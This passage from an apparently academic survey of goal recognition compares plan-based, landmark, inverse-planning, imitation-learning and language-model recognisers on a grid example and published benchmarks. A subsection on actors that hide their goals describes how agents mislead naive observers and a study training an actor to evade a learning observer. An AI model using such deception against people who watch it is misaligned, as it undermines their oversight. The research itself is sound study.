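| 1 north, 4 east, 1 south | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

After four moves east, the costs with and without the observations are 4 and 6 for A, 12 and 4 for B, and 8 and 8 for C. B is now practically impossible, but the balance between A and C has not changed since the first move. Until it moves north, a robot heading for C along the southern edge looks exactly like one heading for A, so the observer would favour A in both cases. Increasing β would strengthen this preference, because it would push the likelihood of A towards 1 and leave that of C at 1/2, raising the posterior of A towards 2/3.

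The last two rows show the detour to A from the previous section, which matched no entry in the observer's library. The 2009 method would fail in the same way, settling on C during the moves east and rejecting all three goals after the move south. The probabilistic version always gives an answer, but here it splits the probability evenly between A and C while the robot is standing on A. This is because the formula depends only on how much including the whole detour adds to the cost of reaching each goal, which is 2 for both A and C.

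Ramírez and Geffner demonstrate the improvement on a larger, 11-by-11 grid with six candidate goals and diagonal moves that cost √2. An agent wanders to one of the goals along a path that is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The 2010 method first favours three of the wrong goals, then a different pair that is also wrong, and identifies the right goal by the eleventh step.

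### What the formula leaves out

The likelihood formula approximates P(O | G), which is in principle the sum of the probabilities of all the plans for G that satisfy O. Ramírez and Geffner let the probability of each plan fall exponentially with its cost, then replace the sum with its largest term. They acknowledge that, as a result, if a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of 1/2, although the other three plans together should be three times as probable as that one.

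This matters on the grid because C has 70 optimal routes. Of these, 35 begin with a move east, 15 with two, 5 with three, and only one with four. If the robot chooses among the optimal routes at random, the probability of the observed moves falls from 1/2 after the first move to 1/70 after the fourth, while the formula's value stays at 1/2. Using 1/70 for C and leaving the other likelihoods alone would raise the posterior of A from 0.64 to 0.98. That would be a better estimate for a robot that chooses its routes at random, but a worse one for a robot that always drives along the southern edge to C.

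Rosa and colleagues do count plans. They take a sample of plans for a goal, give each a weight, and define P(O | G) as the share of the total weight that belongs to plans beginning with O. If the sample were C's 70 optimal routes, weighted equally, four moves east would have probability 1/70. They use the idea to help a planner rather than an observer. During a search, the planner holds many unfinished plans and extends the ones that look most directed towards its goal.

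The priors can matter as much as the likelihoods. After four moves east, the likelihood of A is 1.76 times that of C, but if the warehouse sends twice as many robots to C as to A, C is still the more probable goal. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually no approach uses informative priors, and that researchers assume equal priors instead.

### How good the plans have to be

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains, with 15 problems for each combination of domain and share of actions observed. They compared an optimal planner with LAMA, which finds a plan quickly and can then use the remaining time to improve it.

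With the optimal planner, the hidden goal was among the most likely goals in at least 75% of the problems in every combination, and in all of them once the observer had seen at least half the actions. The runs took up to 2,100 seconds per problem. LAMA nearly always matched these results when it had 240 seconds. When it stopped at its first plan, it did well in most domains but poorly in the one where the agent spells words with blocks. There it identified the right word in 54% of problems when the observer had seen half the actions, and in none when the observer had seen a tenth.

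The method is probably sensitive to poor plans because it subtracts one cost from another. On the small grid, all the evidence for A over C comes from a difference of 2. A planner that overestimated either cost for A by two steps could erase or double this difference.

Even perfect plans do not guarantee that the hidden goal ranks first. In the domain with keys on a grid, it ranked first in only 75% of problems when the observer saw a tenth of the actions. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable, because another goal may make the observed actions more probable. Goal C is in this position after the robot's first move east.

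Two of the six domains used observations from suboptimal plans, which the 2009 method could not have handled reliably. The hidden goal was among the most likely in at least 88% of these problems, but the test was not very demanding because one domain had only two candidate goals and the other had three.

The method needs two plans for every candidate goal, so 20 goals require solving 40 planning problems. To update the answer after each action, an observer must repeat them all, for a total of 2 × |𝒢| × |O| runs of the planner. Meneguzzi and Pereira describe an algorithm by Vered and Kaminka that needs at most |𝒢| × (|O| + 1) runs, and at best one for each goal. For four moves on the grid, that is at most 15 runs instead of 24. They also report that for path planning, Masters and Sardina got similar results from a single observation in less than half the time.

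### Counting landmarks instead of planning

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only way into part of a warehouse is through one doorway, being in the doorway is a landmark for reaching any bay behind it. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) estimates how far an agent has progressed towards each candidate goal by counting the landmarks it has reached, without computing a plan for any of the goals.

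1. The program finds landmarks for each goal. To test a fact, it removes every action that makes the fact true and checks whether the goal is still reachable in the simplified world where actions never delete facts. If the goal is unreachable, the fact is a landmark. Finding all the landmarks is as hard as planning, but this test finds many of them quickly, and the program has to do it only once.
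2. It marks a landmark as achieved if the landmark is true in the initial state, or is a precondition or an added effect of an observed action. It also marks any landmarks that must come earlier, since the agent must have passed through them unseen.
3. It gives each goal a score based on the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved.
4. It returns the goal with the highest score, together with any others within a margin θ of it.

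The paper's example uses another set of lettered blocks, with "red", "bed" and "sad" as the candidate words. The observer sees the hand take E off A and put it on D. A landmark here can be a group of facts that must all be true at once, such as "the hand is holding E and nothing is on D". By a simple count, the agent has achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for "red", 5 of 10 for "bed" and 5 of 11 for "sad".

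Pereira and colleagues refine this count in two ways. The first, goal completion, calculates the share for each part of the goal and averages the results. For "red", the four parts are that nothing is on R (1 of 1 landmarks), E is on D (3 of 3), R is on E (1 of 3) and D is on the table (1 of 3), which average about 0.67. "Bed" scores 0.54 and "sad" 0.58. The second, uniqueness, gives less weight to landmarks that several goals have in common. A landmark counts as 1 if it belongs to one word, 1/2 if it belongs to two, and 1/3 if it belongs to all three. "Red" then scores 0.58, "bed" 0.42 and "sad" 0.44.

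Every plan for a goal must include that goal's landmarks, so the method does not assume that the agent is efficient. It does need facts that no plan can avoid, and the open grid has hardly any. Because the robot can go around any single cell, each goal's only landmarks are the starting cell and the goal itself. All three goals therefore score 1/2 until the robot reaches one of them.

This helps with the detour to A. When the robot arrives, A scores 1 and the other two still score 1/2, so landmarks give the right answer where the cost difference gave a tie. But A also scores 1 if the robot is only passing through on its way to C. The goal-completion score never goes down, so A keeps its 1 after the robot leaves, and C can't tie with it until the robot reaches C.

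Pereira and colleagues prove that if no candidate goal is part of another, then under full observation no wrong goal scores higher than the right one, though a wrong goal may tie with it. Full observation means seeing every action of a complete plan. The agent has achieved its goal by then, so the theorem guarantees nothing about early recognition.

### Speed and accuracy

Pereira and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on thousands of problems in 15 domains. They counted an answer as accurate if the right goal was among those the method returned. The table shows the results for three of the domains with 30% of the actions observed. Each cell gives the accuracy, the average number of goals returned and the average time. The landmark rows use the goal-completion score.

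| Method | Blocks (20 candidates) | Keys on a grid (9) | Dock robots (about 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, top score only | 51%, 1.1 goals, 0.15 s | 82%, 1.6 goals, 0.25 s | 61%, 1.0 goals, 0.54 s |
| Landmarks, θ = 20% | 92%, 7.8 goals, 0.17 s | 89%, 3.3 goals, 0.27 s | 99%, 4.8 goals, 0.56 s |
| Relaxed plans (2009) | 87%, 3.6 goals, 1.7 s | 97%, 1.4 goals, 1.5 s | 81%, 3.3 goals, 3.0 s |
| Cost difference (2010) | 75%, 7.8 goals, 1,281 s | 86%, 1.4 goals, 377 s | 30%, 1.6 goals, 1,476 s |

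Pereira and colleagues conclude that their approach is both faster and more accurate than the others. The results confirm the claim about speed. Counting landmarks never took more than about a second, whereas using relaxed plans took up to 25 seconds and using cost differences took up to about 20 minutes.

The claim about accuracy depends heavily on θ. A margin of 20% raises accuracy in the blocks domain from 51% to 92%, but the method then returns almost eight of the 20 words. Relaxed plans are right nearly as often and return fewer than half as many words. In the domain with keys on a grid, relaxed plans are more accurate at either setting and return fewer goals. Landmarks are also weak when the observer has seen only a few actions, since those may not include any landmarks. With a tenth of the actions observed, the top-scoring goal was correct in only 40% of the blocks problems.

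Landmarks have their clearest advantage on long plans. In the dock-robot problems, where robots move containers between piles, complete plans average 52 actions. When all the actions were observed, landmarks identified the right goal every time in 0.6 seconds. Relaxed plans were right in 68% of these problems and took 25 seconds, while cost differences were right in 57% and took 1,351 seconds. The last figure exceeds the 20-minute limit Pereira and colleagues set for each problem, so the planner probably ran out of time in many cases. If so, the low accuracy reflects the difficulty of planning more than any fault in the 2010 formula.

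The comparison included a 2016 method by Sohrabi and colleagues that generates many plans for each goal and so comes closer to the full sum over plans. The original code was unavailable, so Pereira and colleagues wrote their own version and set it to generate 1,000 plans. Their version exceeded the time limit on every problem outside the one domain with only two candidate goals.

All these results come from a narrow set of test problems. Meneguzzi and Pereira write that most researchers use variations of the 2009 collection, which derives from a competition for planners. Problems that are hard for a planner may not be typical of situations where someone needs to recognise a goal.

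Landmarks can also be used to filter the goals first, so that a planner compares only those that remain. With half the actions observed, this filter cut the 2010 method's time on blocks problems from 1,284 to 445 seconds, but it lowered accuracy from 84% to 52% because it often discarded the right word. In a domain where a ferry carries cars one at a time, it cut the time from 663 to 54 seconds and raised accuracy from 67% to 99%.

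## What recognition assumes and how it fails

Recognisers that use plan libraries, planners or landmarks all rely on assumptions about the actor, its surroundings and the observations. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What’s the Context?*, list 20 assumptions behind methods that use a domain model. They found that researchers often leave these unstated, and that the default is usually the simplest case. The main ones are:

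| Subject | Usual assumption | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Only the actor changes it, and each action has one outcome | Other events change it, or outcomes are uncertain |
| Observations | Some actions may be missing, but every reported action happened | Some reports are false |
| Goal | The actor has one goal and keeps it | It has several goals, or changes its mind |
| Actor's planning | It prefers low-cost plans | It makes mistakes or follows habits |
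| Actor's knowledge | It has the same domain model as the observer | It has different beliefs or costs |
| Actor's attitude | It ignores the observer | It helps or deceives the observer |

Some terms are ambiguous. "Noise" can mean reports of actions that never happened, or actions that did happen but were inefficient, so a method that handles inefficient actions may appear to handle false reports too. "Rational" can mean that the actor follows an optimal plan, or only that it prefers more efficient plans. Masters and Vered recommend using "noise" only for false reports, and prefer the weaker sense of "rational".

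### Actors that make mistakes

The cost-based likelihood in the previous section tolerates some inefficiency over a whole plan. Inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), allows for a mistake at each step. For every candidate goal g, the observer computes a policy in which better actions are more probable:

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_g(s, a′))

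Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for g. The sum covers every action a′ available in s, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The observer multiplies these probabilities over the observed actions and applies Bayes' rule.

On the grid, Q_g(s, a) is minus the number of moves the robot needs to reach g if it starts with a. With β = 1 and equal priors, the two methods give these posteriors for goal A:

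| Moves observed, in order | Step by step | Cost difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 east | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4 east | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 1 north, 4 east | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 north, 4 east, 1 south | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In the step-by-step model, a robot heading for C would have to choose east over north four times in a row, so each move east is evidence against C. The model also breaks the tie at the end of the detour to A, because a robot at (4,1) on its way to C would probably go north.

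Baker and colleagues tried to model how people infer goals. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022), their first model did not match people's judgements, but two later versions did. One let the actor change its goal, and the other gave it subgoals. Masters and Vered came across no other group whose model handles changing goals.

Inverse planning treats a mistake as a slip by an actor that has worked out the best action, but people also make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. One actor uses a key on the first door it meets and can then no longer reach the gem it was after. The cost-based likelihood gives the actor's real goal a probability of zero, because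 no plan that includes the observed actions reaches the gem, which makes the cost of such a plan infinite.

Tan and colleagues instead assume an actor that plans a little at a time:

1. The actor draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can explore.
2. It searches for a plan from its current state. It mostly explores the states that look most promising, with some randomness.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan it has found, and then it plans again.

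The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As new observations arrive, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them, drops the poor ones and sometimes brings back a goal it had dropped. The observer extends a plan only when the actor reaches its end or departs from it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

In a pilot study, Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the actor's goal on ten routes through the maze, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that modelled mistakes step by step. On one route, the actor picked up a key, set off, then went back for a second key. At that point, people's judgements and the model's probabilities both shifted from the yellow gem to the blue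 one. The baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats walking back as a slip the actor could easily make.

The tests of accuracy are less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. The ordinary baseline could not finish computing its policies in three of the four domains, and often did no better than chance. Tan and colleagues therefore added an "oracle" baseline, which sees the routes in advance and concentrates its computation on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the route:

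| Domain | Candidate goals | Limited planning | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 53%, 56%, 67% | 42%, 44%, 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 74%, 74% | 44%, 60%, 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78%, 84%, 91% | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 65%, 87%, 87% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

The new model does better early on in three domains, but by the last reading the oracle does better in all of them. No real observer could use the oracle, so the practical gain is mainly in computation. The inefficient routes also came from the same model of the actor that the new method assumes. A better test used routes by five people, and after three quarters of the route the method still identified the right goal in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems.

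### How people recognise goals

A method that assumes the actor is rational can infer the right goal without describing how people infer it. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* uses data from an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush. In the experiment, 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects that were equally far from it, and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one it would reach. Each person saw seven paths to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

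For each object, people were quickest on the path that stayed furthest from the other object. One of these paths was straight, but the other was about as inefficient as any in the experiment. If people judged by efficiency, they should have been quickest on the straight paths.

The paper compares people's response times with the point at which each algorithm settled on the right object. Three cost-based algorithms, including Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, recognised the objects well but were poor models of people. They settled at identical points on all 14 paths, and these points accounted for 39% of the variation in response times. When the arm was moving towards the first object, they accounted for only 9%, because the algorithms always settled quickly whereas people sometimes hesitated.

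People hesitated most when a path began like one of the paths to the other object, although they saw only one path at a time. The proposed explanation is that they remembered earlier paths and compared each new one with them, building up a plan library during the experiment. The paper tests this with an algorithm that looks for a match among known paths. If it finds none, it assumes the arm will join the nearest known path and then take the best route to the object.

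This algorithm accounted for 69% of the variation, and for 80% when its library left out the path being judged. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it comes from only 14 paths in a single task and the algorithm came after the results it explains. The algorithm also had a nearly complete library from the start, while people saw the paths one by one. Still, the results fit an observer who uses a library where it helps and otherwise works out a plan.

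### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the robot on the grid is heading for a charging point at (4,2), which is not on the observer's list. It moves four cells east and two north, and stops. Using cost differences with β = 1, the observer gives C a probability of 0.96. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so one of them will usually look likely even when they are all wrong. The observer can't detect the error from the calculation either, because a robot heading for C could have made the same six moves.

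The observer could add "some other goal" to the list, but would then have to specify how an actor with an unknown goal behaves. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) say that goals outside the list require additional tools, such as ones that detect unfamiliar behaviour or generate new candidate goals. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only finite lists, whereas people can pursue any number of goals.

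People seem to extend the list of possible goals as they watch. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes a study by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which people saw something move straight towards a place and inferred that the place was its goal, even though they might not have thought of it as one beforehand. This inference relies on the actor being efficient, since an actor on a winding route passes many places without heading clearly towards any.

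### Knowledge that the actor and observer don't share

Most recognisers use the same domain model for the actor and the observer. The observer can then ask, as Masters and Vered put it, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?" The answer can be wrong if the actor's knowledge or beliefs differ from the observer's. Suppose the robot's map shows a pallet at (2,0), on the direct route to A. Going one cell north, four east and one south is then an optimal plan for A. An observer whose map doesn't show the pallet sees an inefficient route to A or the start of an efficient one to C.

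Masters and Vered make the same point about costs. Recognisers usually judge an actor's efficiency by the observer's costs, so an actor that is rational by its own costs may look irrational. An observer can model the actor's beliefs separately, as Baker and colleagues did in later work, but must then infer more from the same actions. After the detour, for instance, the observer would have to consider whether the actor wrongly believed a pallet was there, as well as which of three goals the actor had.

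Recorded data can hide this problem by including information that only the actor has. Rabkina, Kathnaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents*, tested this in the video game Minecraft, with an actor that collects or makes one of seven foods. The actor's record of a move includes the target, such as a particular cow, while an observer would see only which direction the actor walked.

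They compared two recognisers on 100 records of each type. One was the hierarchical planner of Höller and colleagues, which needs a handwritten model of the tasks. The other, AToM, stores past examples with known goals and returns the goal of the example most similar to the new record.

| What the recogniser receives | Hierarchical planner | AToM |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's own plan | 100% | 92% |
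| The actor's record of what it did | 63% | 90% |
| Only what an outsider could see | 30% | 90% |
| The same, with a model adapted to it | 63% | 88% |

Rabkina and colleagues conclude that the planner depends on inside information, and that recognisers benefit from "theory of mind", the ability to reason about another agent's mental states. The last row weakens both claims. Once the researchers adapted its model, the planner did as well without inside information as with it. The fall to 30% therefore came from a mismatch between the model and the records, and the earlier fall from 100% to 63% came from the difference between planning something and doing it. AToM may have succeeded more because it was trained on examples from the same actor than because it reasons about minds. All the records also covered complete tasks, so the results don't show how early either method could have identified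 the goal.

Test data can be biased by the planner that generated it. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* points out that researchers generated nearly all the standard test problems with similar planners, and that these problems don't test how recognition varies across different plans for the same goal. The paper uses a planner to generate five plans for each goal, then tests the landmark method on all of them. In one example with half the actions observed, the method identified the correct arrangement of blocks from only one of the five plans.

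On the new problems, the landmark method's precision (the share of its chosen goals that are correct) depends on how many of five plans it must get right for a goal to count as recognised. With a tenth of the actions observed, precision is 57% if one plan is enough and 13% if all five are required. These figures are 90% and 54% with half the actions observed, and 95% and 93% with all of them. The gap shows that the method can be right about a goal when the actor takes one route and wrong when it takes another. It does not measure how far earlier benchmarks overstated accuracy, because five successes are harder to achieve than one whatever planner produced the data.

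### Actors that hide their goals

Researchers distinguish three types of recognition by whether the actor tries to help or hinder the observer. In keyhole recognition, the actor doesn't know or doesn't care that it is being watched. In intended recognition, the actor tries to make its goal clear. In deceptive recognition, the actor tries to hide its goal or suggest a false one. Keyhole recognition is the default, and researchers call an observer naive if it always assumes this type.

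An agent can deceive a naive observer without lengthening its route. The route to C along the southern edge is optimal, yet it makes the observer favour A for half the journey. The detour to A adds two moves, but it makes the observer favour first B and then C until the last move. Both deceptions work because the observer expects efficient behaviour.

An observer who suspected this would discount the evidence. If he knew that robots heading for C always start along the southern edge, he could not tell from four moves east whether the goal was A or C. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deceptive planner based on model-based recognition that allowed for an observer who was not naive.

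Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied an observer that learns from experience. An actor makes 400 trips across a large grid with obstacles, each to one of five possible destinations. The observer is a small neural network first trained on honest routes. On each trip, it sees roughly the first half of the route and gives a probability for each destination. It then receives the true destination and the rest of the route, and updates itself. The actor receives the observer's probabilities.

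An actor with a fixed deceptive strategy did well at first, but the observer came to associate its early moves with its real destination. An actor that adjusted after each journey kept deceiving the observer for longer, but it was always responding to an observer that had since improved. Cao and colleagues tried to remove this delay by training the actor at two levels. The actor adjusts after each journey, and after every second journey it also changes the strategy those adjustments start from. The second change favours starting strategies that will still work once both sides have adapted.

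This actor kept the probability of its true destination lowest throughout, but took slightly longer routes. In a second test, a pirate chased the actor towards whichever destination the observer thought most likely. The pirate caught all the actors more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for the actor trained at two levels.

The experiment gave the actor an important advantage by telling it, after each trip, how likely the observer had thought each destination was. A cash truck concealing its destination from robbers, the example Cao and colleagues give, wouldn't get that feedback. The observer learned from past routes but didn't try to predict how the actor would change next. An observer that also planned ahead might do better, so the results don't show which side would win in the long run.

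### Learning how actors behave

An observer with enough past examples can learn how actors behave instead of assuming they act efficiently. GRAIL, the method of Elhadad and colleagues, does this with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. It needs a set of demonstrations for each candidate goal.

1. For each goal, the program trains a separate policy on the demonstrations for that goal.
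2. When it observes a new actor, it compares each observed action with the action each policy would have produced in the same state.
3. It returns the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

The simplest version learns directly from pairs of states and actions. Two others also train by acting in the environment, and learn to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. None of the three needs a planner once the policies are trained.

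Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery or to work. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but she always takes the one through a park to the north. If she sets off east, she is probably going to work. A recogniser that only considers distance would miss this and treat both destinations as equally likely.

They reproduced this on a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. Given 20% to 40% of a route, all versions of GRAIL recognised the goal perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found. The comparison method, which learns the value of actions by trial and error and has no information about the actor's habits, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The task was easy for GRAIL because the actor's habitual routes to the two goals started in different directions.

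With six candidate goals, the results were less one-sided:

| Actor | Share of route observed | Trial and error | GRAIL, direct copying | GRAIL, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Inefficient | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Inefficient | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Optimal | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

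The last column gives results for the better of the two versions that practise. Direct copying helps with inefficient actors but does worse than the comparison method with optimal ones. The inefficiency was also very regular, because the actor made unnecessary turns before each action but otherwise kept to the same path. A policy can learn this habit from the seven training demonstrations per goal that Elhadad and colleagues used. An actor that made different mistakes each time would be harder to copy.

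Learned habits do not always lead to earlier recognition. If every past robot heading for C had started along the southern edge, the policies for A and C would agree on the first four moves, and the observer could not tell the two goals apart until the fifth. He would at least avoid favouring A without good reason. The method also assumes that new actors have the same habits as those in the demonstrations, and the tests did not include actors with different habits.

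### Language models as recognisers

Large language models are trained on a lot of text about what people do and why, so they might be able to recognize goals without planning or training on demonstrations. Gusmão and colleagues tested four of them on standard recognition problems. The prompt contains a formal description of the actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The model has to give the goals scores that add up to 1, return the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

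The approach therefore still needs a handwritten domain model, which goes into the prompt instead of a planner. Gusmão and colleagues used four domains: spelling words with blocks, a simple one set on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and dock robots. These are the percentages of problems in which the right goal was among those returned:

| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
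|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

When observations are scarce, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with public weights, returns more goals than the landmark method, which can make it appear to perform better. With a tenth of the actions observed, it returned an average of 4.9 goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for landmarks. With half of the actions observed, its precision was 54%, compared with 64% for landmarks. The two methods were close only when every action was observed, by which time the actor had achieved its goal.

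GPT-4o barely improved as it received more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and made little use of the actor's actions. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, did improve but struggled with long plans. In the dock-robot domain, which has the longest plans, it found the right goal in only 54% of problems after seeing every action, while GPT-OSS-20B and the landmark method both found it in 93%. Qwen averaged far fewer than one goal per problem, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer.

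The explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the models are prompted to write them after the scores. Gusmão and colleagues still found recurring faults in the explanations, including invented details, overconfidence after a few observations, and a preference for goals in certain positions on the list.

### One policy, many goals

Better models and more examples can reduce all these errors, but a deeper problem would remain even if the observer knew what the actor does in every possible state. This problem is clearest in inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a list of candidate goals. The method takes in behaviour and returns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, under which that behaviour would get a high total.

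Suppose the observer knows that the robot takes a shortest route to A from every cell, and that each move carries a penalty of 1. Rewards of 100 and 1,000 for reaching A both fit this policy. The observer could also add a reward of 5 for entering (2,2) and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The two cancel out on any route to A that passes through the cell, so the best routes stay the same. More generally, let Φ(s) be any number assigned to state s. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ changes the total for every route between the same two cells by the same amount. If the observer doesn't know the penalty for a move either, a reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

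These examples assume that the actor is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an actor as a pair (p, R). R is its reward function and p is its planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the observer sees the policy π = p(R). The robot's policy fits all of these pairs:

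- a planner that maximises its reward, with a reward for reaching A and a cost for each move
- a planner that minimises its reward, with all of those signs reversed
- a planner that heads for A whatever its reward function, with a reward for reaching B or no reward at all

All three pairs predict the same move in every cell, so no amount of observation can show which is right. But an assistant needs to know, because it should help the robot reach A if the first pair is right and keep it away from A if the second is.

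It seems natural to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces something, written K. Given the shortest program for π, a programmer can build a planner that ignores its reward by adding a few lines:

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the policy. Conversely, any pair that produces π contains everything needed to compute π, so its program can be shorter than K(π) by at most another constant. The true pair therefore can't be much simpler than the one with no goals in it. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex for humans, because it must also specify which of their actions are mistakes, and the policy alone does not contain that information. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what counts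 as a preference and what counts as an error.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists separate the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a similar construction would produce absurd pairs that fit the same history and are almost as simple. Yet preferring simple theories seems to work well in physics. This is a fair challenge to the idea that a constant difference in length never matters. But the cases differ, because physical theories that agree on every event are equally useful for prediction, while two accounts of a person's goals can agree on everything she does and still imply different ways to help her.

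Another reply is that the shortest program for a person's policy may contain a planner and a set of goals as separate parts. The pair with no goals would then be short only because it contained the real planner and goals. An observer could find them by examining how the program works, even though its length doesn't reveal them. This seems promising, but it requires evidence other than behaviour.

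In practice, researchers avoid the problem by restricting the planner. Baker and colleagues assume that better actions are more probable, and Tan and colleagues assume a limited search. Armstrong and Mindermann say such assumptions are necessary, so these methods do not refute their argument. The assumptions can still be reasonable, since few people would think that someone who walks to the bakery every morning is trying to avoid it and failing.

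Demonstrations with known goals, like those Elhadad and colleagues use, let an observer learn an actor's typical mistakes by comparing what it does with what would best achieve its goal. The observer can then allow for those mistakes when the goal is unknown. But someone has to supply the goal for each demonstration, by setting the task or asking the actor. The observer also has to assume that the actor pursued that goal, and that it makes the same kinds of mistakes when the observer doesn't know its goal.

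## Why an explanation from known goals needs no observations

Every recogniser described so far infers a particular actor's goal from its actions. If the visitor has to name the robot's goal before its first move on the grid, his sequence of observations O is empty.

Every plan contains the empty sequence of actions, so the 2009 method returns every goal that the robot can reach. On the grid, these are A, B and C.

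For the same reason, the 2010 version can't find a plan that leaves the observations out, so the cost of such a plan is infinite. The likelihood P(O | G) is then 1 for every goal, and Bayes' rule gives

P(G | O) = P(G) / Σ P(H) = P(G)

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals H and equals 1. The posterior is just the prior, so all three goals stay at 1/3. If the warehouse sends twice as many robots to C as to each of the others, C starts at 1/2. But that figure comes from records of other robots, and it would be the same for any robot in the starting cell.

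The other methods do no better without observations. Kautz's observer, who assumes as few End events as possible, would conclude that the robot has no plan. The landmark method gives the three goals on the grid equal scores. In other domains, its scores can differ before the first action because more of one goal's landmarks may already be true. Those differences come from the starting state and would be the same whatever the actor's goal.

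The engineer opens the robot's program, finds at(4,4) stored as the goal, and gives C a probability of 1. She is certain because she can read the goal, which the visitor has to infer from the robot's moves. Identifying one of three equally likely goals takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. She gets all of it from one line of the program, while the visitor gets about 0.3 bits from the first move east, using the 2010 formula with β = 1.

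She can be only as sure of the goal as she is that the line she read is correct. If one copy of the program in ten shows the wrong goal, she should give C a probability of 0.9. Explaining every move in her copy's plan in terms of C would not raise that probability, because the explanations would fit the copy equally well if it were wrong.

| | Goal recognition | Explanation from a known goal |
|---|---|---|
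| Input | Domain model, candidate goals, priors and observed actions | Stored goal, with a plan, a tree of goals or a domain model; often a log as well |
| Output | One or more goals, or a probability for each | Reasons for an action, a plan or the choice of a goal |
| Main assumptions | The real goal is on the list, and the actor behaves as the model predicts | The stored goal is current and controls the behaviour |
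| Typical user | An outsider, such as an assistant or a security monitor | Someone with access to the program, or a person the program serves |
| Typical error | The wrong goal | The wrong reason for an action, or a stored goal that has no effect |

An outsider can use both methods in turn. Čyras and colleagues note that one may need to recognise an agent's goals before giving a rationale for its behaviour. The visitor could infer C from the robot's moves and then use C to explain its turn north. If he gives C a probability of 0.81, his confidence in an explanation that depends on C can't exceed 0.81.

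### "Compiling observations away"

Ramírez and Geffner's method still needs observations, although researchers sometimes describe its rewriting step as "compiling observations away." "Compile" here means to translate, as a compiler translates source code into machine instructions.

Suppose the visitor sees the robot move east. Let p be the new fact that stands for this move. The extended goal for A is then {at(4,0), p}, and the extended goals for B and C also include p. The planner receives no separate list of observations, but p is in the problem only because the visitor saw the move. If he deletes p, he has three ordinary planning problems and no evidence about which one the robot is solving.

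The added goals also belong only to the planner's problem. The planner must find a route that includes the move east, even if the robot never had "move east at some point" as a goal.

### Reading reasons from a tree of goals

BDI agents are the clearest case of explanation from known goals, because their programs store goals explicitly. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes the usual design, in which each plan in the agent's library has a trigger, a condition and a body of steps. When an event, such as the arrival of a new goal, matches the trigger and the agent believes the condition is true, the agent adopts the plan as an intention.

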